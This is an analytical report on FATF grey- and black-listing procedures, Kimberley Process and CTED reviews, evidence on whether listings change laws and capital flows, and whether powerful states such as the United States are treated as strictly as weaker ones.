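If a substantial rating counts as two points, a moderate one as one and a low one as zero, the country in the second row scores 11 and the country in the third row scores 10. Yet FATF refers only the country with the higher score. One reason to give low ratings extra weight is that launderers can exploit a system through one part that hardly works. But the difference between moderate and low is a matter of judgement, and here it decides whether a government has one year or three.

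Every delegation can work out which rating would change a country's track, so that rating is likely to attract the most lobbying. A new review body that used thresholds could have its outside reviewers re-examine any rating that would on its own change a country's track, and publish their reasons.

### The observation period and the roadmap

A country under active ICRG review first has an observation period, generally 12 months. The period starts when FATF's Plenary adopts the country's evaluation, if it is a FATF member, or its roadmap of key recommended actions, if it is a member of a regional body. Before the Plenary adopts a roadmap, the ICRG's joint group for the region can propose changes to the regional body's list of actions.

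When the period ends, the joint group examines what the country has done. If it has fully or largely addressed its key recommended actions, it leaves the process without appearing on a public list. Otherwise the joint group consults the government and writes a revised roadmap with a deadline for each action. FATF then asks senior politicians to commit to it.

FATF puts a country on the grey list once the country has agreed to the revised roadmap and the Plenary has adopted it. Grey-listing therefore means that a country has serious weaknesses and has promised to reform. If a country refuses to make that promise, FATF issues a harsher public statement.

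The four countries that FATF added to its grey list in February and June 2026 had more than a year's warning. According to the dates in FATF's *grey list* (2026), Papua New Guinea was listed 17 months after its evaluation was adopted, Bosnia and Herzegovina after 18, Iraq after 19 and Kuwait after 20.

Kuwait and Bosnia and Herzegovina had made very different amounts of progress. FATF said that Kuwait had made significant progress on "the vast majority" of the recommendations in its evaluation, and gave it a plan with three items. Bosnia and Herzegovina's plan had nine. FATF's list gives both countries the same label, so a bank that looks only at the label will miss the difference.

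A country can also come under review without a bad evaluation. Any FATF or regional delegation can nominate a country if it has direct and specific knowledge of a serious problem, such as a persistent refusal to help foreign investigators. If the Plenary accepts the nomination, the country gets no observation period. This lets FATF respond when a government dismantles its controls between evaluations. The delegation must supply concrete evidence, which matters because a government could also use a nomination to pursue a political quarrel.

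### Which countries the ICRG reviews first

Meeting an ICRG criterion does not always lead to active review. The group gives priority to a country if any of these applies:

- It is a FATF member.
- The World Bank classes it as high-income, unless its financial sector consists of two or fewer banks.
- Its broad money, roughly its cash and bank deposits, exceeds $10 billion.

Other countries go into FATF's "ICRG pool". Experts still analyse their progress, normally through their regional body and after about three years. Two countries outside FATF could therefore have identical ratings but face very different pressure. One with $12 billion of broad money would normally have a year before it risked the grey list, while a poorer one with $8 billion would probably have three years and no immediate prospect of listing.

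The ICRG can start an active review of any country in the pool at any time, and the Secretariat reports on the risks in these countries at each Plenary.

FATF has a further rule for the least developed countries, a group of very poor states identified by the United Nations. If such a country has more than $10 billion of broad money, ICRG members can agree by consensus that it poses no significant risk and put it in the pool. If they review it instead, its observation period normally lasts two years, though they can agree to shorten it to one year because of the risk.

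These rules make sense for a body that mainly aims to protect the world's financial system, because a weak bank regulator in a large financial centre can do more damage abroad than one in a country with few foreign transactions. They do less to protect people in a small country whose officials are stealing from them. This reasoning does not settle whether the resulting lists treat countries fairly.

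### The lists after October 2026

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. A US Treasury agency's notice in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) mentions no additions, which leaves 18 jurisdictions on the list.

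| List | Jurisdictions | What FATF asks other countries to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Grey list** | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Consider the weaknesses when judging risk |
| **Black list** | Myanmar | Apply enhanced due diligence |
| **Black list** | Iran, North Korea | Apply countermeasures |

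Enhanced due diligence means closer checks on customers and transactions. A bank might ask where a customer's money came from, require a senior manager to approve the account, and watch payments more carefully. Governments can go further with countermeasures, such as stopping the listed country's banks from opening branches on their territory or limiting financial dealings with the country.

FATF does not ask for either against countries on the grey list. It also tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers, and asks governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid, the work of legitimate charities or money that migrants send home. National law can be stricter. Britain used to require enhanced checks on customers from countries on either list. Since 30 June 2026 it has required them automatically only for customers from black-listed countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering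 Advisory Notice* (2026). Firms must still apply them wherever they find a high risk, which can include a customer from a grey-listed country, so British banks may remain cautious.

### When a country misses its deadlines

A grey-listed country normally reports its progress at every second Plenary, or at every one if it has missed the deadlines for most of its actions. About a year after its politicians promise to reform, the ICRG considers its overall progress. The group can find that progress insufficient if the country has missed most of its deadlines or stopped cooperating. Under the procedures, FATF then issues a public statement calling for enhanced due diligence. If the country still does not complete its roadmap, FATF can call for countermeasures.

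FATF does not always follow this sequence quickly. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021. Five years later, all its deadlines had expired with six actions unfinished, but it remained on the grey list and FATF was still encouraging it to finish. Cameroon had also missed its deadlines three years after making its commitment.

There is a good argument for patience with Haiti. FATF acknowledged the country's social, economic and security problems, and tougher banking restrictions would do little to help a government struggling to control its territory. But other governments can see that missing a deadline does not necessarily lead to the black list. FATF could keep some pressure on them to meet deadlines by publishing its reasons for each extension and setting a new date.

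FATF increased the pressure on Vietnam at the October Plenary by putting the country on notice over its slow reforms, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

### The visit before removal

A country cannot leave the grey list just by passing laws. Kenya and Kuwait, for example, must increase money laundering investigations and prosecutions. Once the ICRG decides that a country has completed its roadmap, it sends a team to check that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

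The team has at least five people, including members of the joint group who have followed the country's progress. It meets officials, private firms and a minister or equivalent, and should visit the financial intelligence unit where relevant. It then reports to the ICRG, which decides whether the country is ready to leave.

The visit normally takes two days. That may be enough to confirm that an agency has hired the promised investigators, especially if the team already knows the country, but it is too short to examine many case files or find out whether the police have changed how they work. The team must therefore rely heavily on the progress reports that led to the visit.

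The four countries removed in October had all reached this stage in June. Monaco had promised reforms in June 2024. FATF credited it with finishing the staffing and resourcing of its financial intelligence unit, asking other countries more often to help seize criminal assets, and giving more resources to investigating judges and prosecutors. Monaco was on the list for about two years and four months, Côte d'Ivoire for two years, Bulgaria for three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four.

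A country's effectiveness ratings stay the same until its next full evaluation, even if it leaves the list before then, though it can ask for better technical ratings sooner. A bank that reads an old evaluation may therefore see low ratings for a system that FATF has since found much improved, so it should also read the removal statement.

### The Kimberley Process: exclusion from the trade

The Kimberley Process has a simpler and harsher sanction. If it suspends a country, the other participants stop accepting that country's rough diamonds. Suspension can happen within weeks, as it did to the Republic of Congo in 2004. Speed matters because stones are hard to trace once they have been mixed with others and cut.

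Suspending a whole country can close its legal export route without stopping the trade, as happened in the Central African Republic. A rebel coalition called Séléka seized the capital in March 2013, and in May the Kimberley Process suspended the country. The suspension applied to all its rough diamonds, including stones from areas where rebels did not profit from mining. UN experts estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats out of the country since the suspension.

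In 2015 members agreed to let individual districts resume exports if they met the scheme's requirements and armed groups were not systematically active there. A monitoring team would oversee these exports. Legal exports resumed from the south-west in 2016. In November 2024, more than 11 years after the suspension, the plenary in Dubai lifted the remaining restrictions.

Approving districts one at a time gave local officials a reason to improve controls before the whole country was ready. But smugglers could now bring stones from a prohibited district into an approved one and claim that diggers had found them there, so the monitors had to check whether each district could plausibly have produced the diamonds it exported.

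Members had also improvised the partial restrictions on Zimbabwe's exports in 2009. A body that expects to use exclusion should agree in advance on its partial sanctions and the evidence required to lift each one. Otherwise members have to negotiate the rules while the country and its trading partners are losing money.

### CTED: a progress report and a briefing

CTED cannot list a state or impose any comparable sanction. Its follow-up ends with the nine-month progress report and an oral briefing within 15 months if the Counter-Terrorism Committee asks for one. The Security Council can impose sanctions under the UN Charter, but this procedure does not link them to poor assessments.

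CTED can offer help more quickly than FATF can threaten a listing, because it may refer a state's needs to organisations that provide assistance as soon as it identifies them, before the committee adopts the report. A government that wants passport scanners therefore has a reason to cooperate even though it faces no penalty for refusing, but one that does not want help, or objects to a recommendation on human rights, has much less reason to act.

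The nine-month deadline also suits some recommendations better than others. Hungary might be able to connect its border posts to INTERPOL's network in that time, but rewriting the terrorism offence in its criminal code could take much longer. CTED could ask each state to propose a date for every recommendation, and the committee could use the oral briefing to ask about any dates the state had missed or failed to propose.

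## Do reviews change laws and enforcement?

Countries that FATF lists publicly do pass the laws it asks for. There is much less evidence that they enforce them better, and even less that money laundering or terrorism declines as a result. Governments also fear that a listing will drive away foreign money, but researchers disagree about whether it does and by how much.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

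Comparing a country's laws before and after its evaluation report can miss much of the effect. Governments know roughly when assessors will visit, and only laws in force by the end of the visit count towards the ratings, so they have good reason to reform before then.

The effect of listing is also hard to isolate by comparing listed countries with unlisted ones. FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, so they have more room to improve. They may also have a banking crisis or an insurgency that would deter investors even without a listing. A listing also comes with a plan of action, regular progress reports and often foreign advisers, any of which might explain a reform.

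### New laws

FATF first published a list of "non-cooperative" jurisdictions in 2000. *Globalization, Terrorist Finance, and Global Conflict* (2002) records that most of the nearly 20 jurisdictions FATF targeted passed new laws against money laundering within two years. *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) describes the results as mixed, with some countries complying only partly or not at all. FATF added no countries after 2002 and suspended the process after removing the last one in 2006, largely because the IMF and the World Bank had strongly criticised it.

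The best evidence about the present list, which dates from February 2010, comes from the political scientist Julia Morse. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. She expanded the argument in a 2022 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, she said that fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001, about 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later.

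In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 per cent of those it never listed. Almost every listed country had one within five years of being listed, while an unlisted country had only about a 25 per cent chance of adopting one over the same length of time. Morse also says listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law, which presumably refers to the chance at any given moment. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt one than some listed countries.

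Four-fifths of the never-listed countries also lacked a strong law in 2009, so room for improvement cannot explain this gap. But FATF told listed countries to fix their laws and kept them on the list until they made progress. The figures therefore show that governments wanted to get off the list, but not why they wanted to.

Morse's explanation is the market reaction that FATF itself describes, which she calls market enforcement. Regulators heavily fine banks that do not examine riskier customers more closely. Banks therefore need a way to decide which countries are risky, and FATF's list is clear and easy to put into a computer model. The extra checks make payments slower and more expensive, so the listed country's own banks, which normally resist regulation, start lobbying their government for stricter rules.

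She found that the countries that complied fastest were those where cross-border banking mattered most, which fits this well. Her case studies fit less clearly. Foreign bank lending to the Philippines barely changed when FATF first listed the country, and fell sharply only after FATF threatened a more serious listing. Lending to Turkey also fell, but FATF was threatening to suspend Turkey's membership at the time, so fear of the markets may not have been the main reason Turkey changed its law.

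### Does a listing drive money away?

Four studies show how far apart the answers are:

| Study | Listed countries in sample | Years | What it measured | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Morse** | 10 | 2010–2015 | Cross-border bank liabilities | Fall of about 15% |
| **Case-Ruchala and Nance** | 47 | 2010–2015 | Cross-border bank liabilities | No significant change |
| **Kida and Paetzold** | 28 | 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | Fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
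| **Lagarda and Verastegui** | 45 | 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows | Fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Case-Ruchala and Nance checked Morse's result. Her data covered 47 listed countries, but her model also used economic measures such as debt and interest rates, and the software dropped every observation missing one of these, leaving only ten listed countries. They first removed the economic measures but kept the same ten countries, and the fall in bank liabilities hardly changed. When they then put the other 37 countries back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Morse's result seems to have depended on which countries had complete data.

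In later work, the same two researchers also found no consistent harm to portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Using a newer method designed for cases where countries receive a "treatment" at different times, they found no significant fall in bank liabilities. But the estimate was compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so it cannot rule out a loss as large as the one Morse reported. Their simpler comparison was more precise and did appear to rule out such a loss, but it did not account for other economic changes in each country.

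*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF study by Kida and Paetzold (2021), covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidate variables, including credit ratings, exchange rates and US interest rates, and used an algorithm to select those that best predicted either capital inflows or listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with the selected variables held constant. They found that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with an uncertainty range of 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP.

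In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) first used a similar method and found a much smaller effect. They also compared each country's inflows just before and just after FATF published its decision, reasoning that most other conditions would not change suddenly on that date, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

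### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they use different units. Morse's 15 per cent is a share of bank liabilities, so it cannot be compared with a percentage of GDP. The IMF and Inter-American Development Bank figures can be compared because both use quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, the IMF estimate means a loss of $1.9 billion in a quarter, and the development bank's range means a loss of $325 million to $650 million.

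The size of the estimated fall also depends on the dates chosen. Kida and Paetzold averaged inflows from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. When they shortened this to one quarter on each side, the fall shrank from 7.6 to 4.8 per cent. The longer period may include investors who leave early or react late, but it also gives unrelated events more time to affect the result.

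The IMF's sample consisted mainly of poorer countries, where capital inflows seem to fall more. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell by about 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 1.2 per cent in advanced ones. Even the larger figure is only about half of the IMF's lowest estimate, so the mix of countries cannot explain most of the gap between the two studies.

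The remaining difference probably comes from the years covered and how each study adjusted for global shocks. The IMF study compared countries within the same year and adjusted separately for the financial crisis. The development bank's study compared countries within the same quarter, which should filter out sudden global events better. The IMF result also rests on little data, since fewer than one in 100 of its observations fell in the period around a listing.

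The lower estimate is more credible, but it also has a weakness. Without economic controls, Lagarda and Verastegui found no significant fall in bank inflows, much as Case-Ruchala and Nance had. The effect became significant after Lagarda and Verastegui added variables such as US interest rates. This is puzzling, because US interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, and the model already compared countries within quarters. Adding controls can also remove countries with missing data, which was the problem with Morse's sample. Lagarda and Verastegui did repeat the analysis on a common set of countries and dates, and they report similar but less precise results.

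They also convert their findings into a total cost of about 1 per cent of annual GDP, counting both lower inflows and higher outflows. They appear to divide the quarterly effect by about four, so the figure describes a loss lasting one quarter. If inflows stayed equally low all year, the cost would be several times higher.

Payment records suggest a more modest disruption. Kida and Paetzold cite a study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who used monthly data from the SWIFT bank messaging network for 2004 to 2014. The number of payments sent to a country fell by 7 to 10 per cent after FATF listed it, while the number sent from the country did not change consistently. These counts don't show how much money the payments carried, but this result and the two GDP studies all point to less money coming in.

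A listing probably reduces inflows to some countries, particularly poorer ones that depend on foreign banks. The average loss is likely well below 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, but no estimate is reliable enough for a finance minister to use in a budget.

Some of the missing money may still have arrived through other channels. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that people may switch to informal transfer systems or cryptocurrency, which their data do not cover. Such a switch could undermine efforts to stop money laundering. The IMF study found only a slight rise in the unexplained items in countries' international accounts, a possible sign of hidden flows.

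### Governments may act on fear alone

Case-Ruchala and Nance argue in their later work that the belief that listings do financial harm is enough to make governments work hard to avoid them, even if the actual harm is small. Officials expect banks to punish a listed country, so they pass the required laws, and other governments take this as proof that the threat is real.

To find out what banks do in practice, the two researchers interviewed people who work on bank compliance, including employees of companies that sell customer checks to banks. These companies provide detailed, constantly updated information about individual clients and combine FATF's list with many others. One company's employees said its software gave FATF's lists no special weight. A questionnaire that large international banks use to vet other banks refers to FATF's standards in several places but has no questions about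 its lists.

Lagarda and Verastegui describe banks differently. They say many banks' automated systems update a country's risk category when FATF publishes its decision, which can trigger extra checks at once. The drop in inflows at publication supports this account, but they inferred the reason from the timing and did not observe banks' decisions. The interviews are more direct evidence of how banks decide, but there were only about seven, nearly all with people at Western institutions, and a compliance officer might not know how colleagues in the lending department use the list.

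Each account could be true of some banks. A large bank with good data on each client can ignore the country's label, while a smaller one may find it cheaper to stop serving the country. The argument about belief also needs more support. Officials say in interviews that they fear the lists, but they might also be responding to embarrassment, to pressure from the United States or to the advice that comes with a listing.

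If governments respond mainly because they fear the consequences of being listed, a new review's list could influence them before it had done any measurable damage. That influence might fade once several countries had been listed without obvious loss.

### Enforcement has improved less than the law

FATF reached a similar conclusion in April 2022, when it reviewed the fourth-round results for its own members and the wider network. It reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 Recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Results were much weaker. For example, about half of countries had the laws needed to prevent criminals from hiding behind companies, but only 9 per cent were using them effectively.

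The 2012 and 2022 figures come from different versions of the standards, so the comparison is inexact. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement FATF caused. But a rise that large in ten years would be surprising if the reviews had made no difference.

The newest evaluations show a similar gap between laws and effectiveness. Malaysia, Canada and Türkiye have nearly all the laws FATF calls for, but of their 33 effectiveness ratings, 15 were substantial, 18 were moderate and none was high. Three countries are too few to generalize from, though they include two FATF members that have been through several rounds of review.

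Nershi gives an example of how good legal ratings can coexist with weak enforcement. Ninety-six per cent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime, yet leaked files from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. A parliament can create an offence quickly, but supervisors need staff, skill and political backing to take on a major bank.

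Reviews sometimes seem to affect enforcement. Malaysia's first convictions for terrorist financing and the surge in German banks' reports of suspicious transactions both followed evaluations, though they might have happened anyway. Assessors can also count convictions and reports, so a government under review has reason to increase them whether or not that catches more criminals.

### Is there less terrorism or money laundering?

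Researchers can count terrorist attacks, but they have no reliable measure of money laundering, so nobody can say whether reviews have reduced it.

*Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity* (Davis, 2024) compared attacks in 190 countries between 1980 and 2018, before and after each country joined the UN convention against terrorist financing. Joining was associated with 14 per cent fewer attacks and 25 per cent fewer deaths in a database that includes domestic terrorism, and with 64 per cent fewer attacks in a database limited to attacks that crossed borders in some way.

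There are good reasons to doubt that the convention caused these results. Davis used the date a state joined in place of the date it passed a domestic law, assuming that states usually pass one within three months. Morse's figures suggest that many took much longer, since only about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009. International attacks were also declining worldwide over the period, and Davis lists no control for such trends. Without one, a country that joined during the decline would appear to have benefited even if joining had no effect.

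The two databases also give different results for countries with good regulators, which should have been best at enforcing the new laws. The convention's apparent benefit disappeared in these countries in the database that includes domestic attacks, but was greater there than elsewhere in the international database.

Davis has also tested FATF's lists directly, with much less encouraging results. *Greylisted and Red Flags*, her 2025 commentary on the work, published by Insight Threat Intelligence, reports that terrorism was still increasing in countries three years after FATF listed them. The result was statistically significant in seven of eight versions of the analysis. Davis calls the finding preliminary and does not think FATF should abandon its lists.

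The finding should not count heavily against the lists, because FATF has listed countries at war, including Syria and Yemen, and the model has no variable for war. The lists may have done nothing to reduce terrorism there, or attacks might have risen even faster without them. Morse, who shared her data on the lists with Davis, is similarly careful about her own evidence. She said in her talk that strong laws are associated with fewer attacks, but that governments worried about terrorism may be passing those laws and taking other measures too.

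The lack of evidence about crime matters because the rules are expensive. Morse put the cost of compliance for financial institutions in the United States and Canada alone at about $31–32 billion. She also described Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge local businesses more. FATF is only partly responsible for this, because new rules on bank capital also contributed.

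### What happens when there is no list?

Most studies examine the listing, which follows only the worst evaluations, and hardly any isolate the effect of the evaluation itself. Lagarda and Verastegui come closest for financial effects. They found a somewhat larger fall in inflows when they measured from the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, so some investors evidently react early. But they could not date the draft reports and negotiations consistently enough to test the effect of each stage.

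Comparing countries' laws before and after FATF introduced its new list gives a rough test of whether reviews alone change laws. For most of the 2000s, resolution 1373 required every state to make terrorist financing a crime, and both the UN and FATF were reviewing countries, but FATF had stopped adding names to its first list. Few countries passed laws that Morse considered strong until the new list was introduced, and most did within about six years after that.

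This is some of the best evidence that reviews work better when they carry a public consequence, but it is not conclusive. Many states had passed weaker laws after 2001, perhaps partly because of the UN, and some may have been ready to improve them by 2010. Earlier reviews could also have identified the gaps that the list then pushed governments to close.

Researchers could test the effect of reviews better by comparing countries that FATF evaluated early in a round with similar countries it had not yet evaluated, excluding any that it listed. They could also compare countries whose ratings narrowly met the threshold for ICRG review with those that narrowly missed it. This second comparison could mislead, because governments lobby hardest over those ratings, and countries that avoid review may just have better diplomats. A new review body could make the question much easier to answer by choosing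 the order of its first reviews at random.

### The Kimberley Process and CTED

For CTED, there is little evidence beyond the history of those laws. Bonnefont and colleagues found no objective data on whether its assessments improve compliance, and confidentiality makes it hard for outside researchers to collect any. Hungary's report can show what CTED recommended to one government, but not whether states take the recommended steps more often than they would have without the advice.

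The evidence on Kimberley reviews consists almost entirely of individual cases. The Republic of Congo tightened its controls to regain its place after being excluded from the trade. This is fairly convincing evidence that exclusion can lead a state to tighten its controls, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an ordinary review visit. In Zimbabwe, some reviewers saw improvement while campaigners continued to report abuses.

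The civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, which had made conflict diamonds notorious, both ended in 2002, the year before certification began. This weakens another claim by supporters, that the scheme caused the decline in conflict diamonds. The scheme may have helped to prevent a revival, though that is much harder to show.

Diamond trade statistics would allow a better test of whether review visits work than anything available for CTED. If visits improve controls, the gap between the exports a country reports and the imports its partners record should narrow more after a visit than it does in countries still awaiting one. No one seems to have published that comparison.

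## Are powerful states judged as strictly as weak ones?

On 1 December 2026 FATF published an evaluation that rated the United States low on transparency about who owns companies, the same rating as ten years earlier. FATF did not refer the country to the ICRG, the group that proposes countries for the grey list. Any country with the same set of ratings would also have avoided referral, so the decision does not show favouritism.

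A review system can favour powerful states by examining them less often, judging them less strictly, or not listing them when it would list other states with the same ratings. It can also treat all states the same but rely on a penalty that hurts powerful states less.

### Are they reviewed as often?

FATF does not appear to treat its powerful members more leniently. The United States waited ten years between its last two evaluations, which was about the average in earlier rounds, and the new cycle is six years for everyone. Rich members are also being evaluated early in the new cycle. FATF (2026) adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February, followed by Canada and Türkiye in June and the United States in October.

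In the UN system, the five permanent members of the Security Council help choose which states CTED visits each year, and they always have a say in the reports on themselves. The number of visits CTED makes to them is weak evidence of how strict it is, because most of its reports stay confidential.

### The United States and company ownership

In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant with Recommendation 24, on the ownership of companies, and rated its effectiveness in this area low. Someone could set up an American company without telling any authority who really owned it. Congress responded in January 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to report their real owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

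Companies began reporting their owners on 1 January 2024. Less than three months later, FATF raised the United States' technical rating by two steps to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). American companies had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025, when FinCEN exempted them. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (Cohn, *FinCEN ends beneficial ownership reporting*, 2026). Foreign businesses must still report owners who are not American (Fitzgerald, *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*, 2026).

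FATF's published rating remained "largely compliant" for about 20 months after the exemption, before the new evaluation lowered it to "partially compliant". *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece by a writer on offshore finance, quotes the main findings. The assessors said the United States had not shown that the narrower rule was proportionate to its risks. They expected about 11,667 foreign companies a year to report, whereas the original law was meant to cover 32 million companies.

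FATF has asked the United States to restore the missing information within three years, but FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the reports that exempted companies had already filed, citing privacy and data security. Those concerns are reasonable for a database of this size, but deleting the records would make FATF's request harder to meet. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that it would also affect banks, which had hoped to use the database to check their customers.

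*OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the OECD, like FATF, has criticised the United States. In June 2026 it found the country only partially compliant with OECD requirements on ownership information. Reviewers are evidently willing to criticise the most powerful member of the system, though they have not yet persuaded it to change course.

### Why FATF did not refer the United States

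The assessors gave the United States a second low rating, for its supervision of non-financial businesses. Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and the firms that set up companies are still largely outside its money laundering rules. Türkiye also had two low ratings in 2019 and was later put on the grey list.

| Evaluation | High or substantial | Moderate | Low | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
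| **Türkiye, 2019** | 2 | 7 | 2 | ICRG review, then grey list |
| **United States, 2026** | 9 | 0 | 2 | Enhanced follow-up |

The difference is in the other nine outcomes. Under the written rules, two low ratings lead to referral only if a country has at least nine moderate or low ratings in total, and the United States had only two.

The threshold itself is easier to criticise because it counts weak outcomes regardless of how much damage each one does abroad. A corrupt official in Africa or Asia can hide stolen money behind an American company, so one low rating in the United States may matter more to other countries than several moderate ones in a small economy. FATF already considers the size of a financial sector when it decides which countries to review first, and it could add size to the referral criteria too. For example, it could refer any major financial centre that repeatedly receives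 a low rating on company ownership.

### The shell-company experiment

Ratings depend on assessors' judgement, so ratings alone cannot show whether assessors are lenient towards rich countries. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested firms' behaviour directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a company that could not be traced to them.

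The researchers varied the emails at random. Some appeared to come from ordinary customers in countries with little corruption. Others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, offered to pay extra for secrecy, or mentioned the international rules. The researchers then recorded whether each firm replied and whether it asked for certified proof of identity, as the FATF standards require. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none.

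Firms in tax havens and developing countries were more likely to follow the rules than firms in rich countries. Nershi cites low compliance rates in the United States and Britain. Havens may have done better because they had been under pressure for years. The Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, for example, were on FATF's first blacklist in 2000, which gave them good reason to police their company agents afterwards.

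The experiment has limits. No firm completed a sale, so some might have asked for documents later, and others may have ignored an email because it looked suspicious. American agents were mostly not breaking American law, which did not require them to identify their customers. But FATF identified this same gap, and the poor ratings it gave the United States fit the experiment's results well.

Britain's rating is harder to interpret. In 2018 FATF rated it substantial on company ownership, but only moderate on the supervision of businesses such as company agents. Britain had introduced a public register of owners after the experiment, so the ownership rating may reflect real progress. To test whether FATF grades rich countries generously, someone would have to repeat the experiment shortly before a set of evaluations and compare the results with the ratings.

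### Who is on the grey list

After the October 2026 Plenary, the 18 jurisdictions on the grey list were spread across these regions:

| Region | Jurisdictions listed |
|---|---|
| **Middle East** | 5 |
| **Africa** | 4 |
| **Asia-Pacific** | 4 |
| **Americas** | 4 |
| **Europe** | 1 |

None of the 18 jurisdictions on the list is itself a FATF member, and no G7 country has ever been listed. Bosnia and Herzegovina is the only listed jurisdiction in Europe, though the four in the Americas include the British Virgin Islands, a British territory.

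The regional makeup of FATF's list can change quickly. In June 2025, Insight Threat Intelligence counted 12 African countries on the list and argued that listing fell disproportionately on the Global South. FATF has since removed eight of them, including Algeria and Namibia in June 2026. Most listed countries are still poor or middle-income, but this could be because poorer governments have weaker controls. To show bias, a critic would need to find a rich country that stayed off the list despite having the same ratings that put a poorer country on it.

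There is a stronger case that the first blacklist was biased. FATF drew it up by reviewing non-member countries, and Nershi argues that the choice of countries was political and didn't reliably reflect where money was being laundered. FATF put pressure on its members in other ways, such as threatening to expel Austria over a financial secrecy law, which Austria then dropped.

### Allies of the United States

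FATF grey-listed Türkiye, a NATO member, in October 2021 and the United Arab Emirates, a major financial centre and US partner, in March 2022. Zerden (2022), a former US Treasury official, takes these listings as a sign of FATF's independence, since both governments had been making reforms. He was writing in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Julia Morse's book on the lists. Morse found that at least 18 official US allies had been on the grey list. She also describes limits on US influence in FATF, where any member has to argue on narrow technical points and build a coalition.

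A count of listed allies cannot rule out favouritism, because FATF might have tolerated worse ratings from allies than from others before listing them. The time between evaluation and listing is a rough check. FATF listed Türkiye and the Emirates each about two years after adopting their evaluations, compared with 17 to 20 months for the four countries it listed in 2026. But FATF paused its reviews for several months during the pandemic, which could account for most of the difference.

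The Emirates left the list in February 2024, after just under two years, and Türkiye in June 2024, after two years and eight months. Côte d'Ivoire also left after two years, so these exits were not unusually fast. But a rich government can more easily hire investigators and build databases to meet its deadlines, while Haiti has been on the list for more than five years. The same deadlines are therefore harder for a poor state to meet, even if FATF enforces them evenly.

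Some European politicians thought FATF had removed the Emirates too soon. In April 2024 the European Parliament refused to take the country off the EU's own high-risk list, and members cited evasion of the sanctions on Russia. The EU removed it the following year.

The EU had already found it hard to list powerful countries. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed a list with 11 jurisdictions that FATF had not listed, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. Lin reports that the United States rejected the list, as did every EU government except Belgium, which abstained. Saudi Arabia had lobbied intensely, and one EU official said it had threatened to cut contracts. The Commission's criteria may have been too broad, but a threat to cancel contracts does not show that a finding about banking rules is wrong, and few small states could make such a threat.

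### Russia: suspended but not listed

FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It has never suspended any other member. Russia can no longer take part in FATF's meetings but must still carry out the standards, and it remains a member of the Eurasian Group, one of the regional bodies.

Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to put Russia on the black list, citing its dealings with Iran and North Korea, but has not succeeded. Listing needs consensus, and FATF's members include China, India and others that have stayed close to Russia. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russia had warned India and other countries that defence and energy deals could suffer if they did not help it avoid a listing.

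Russia was less well protected before it joined FATF. FATF put the country on its first blacklist in June 2000, removed it in 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003.

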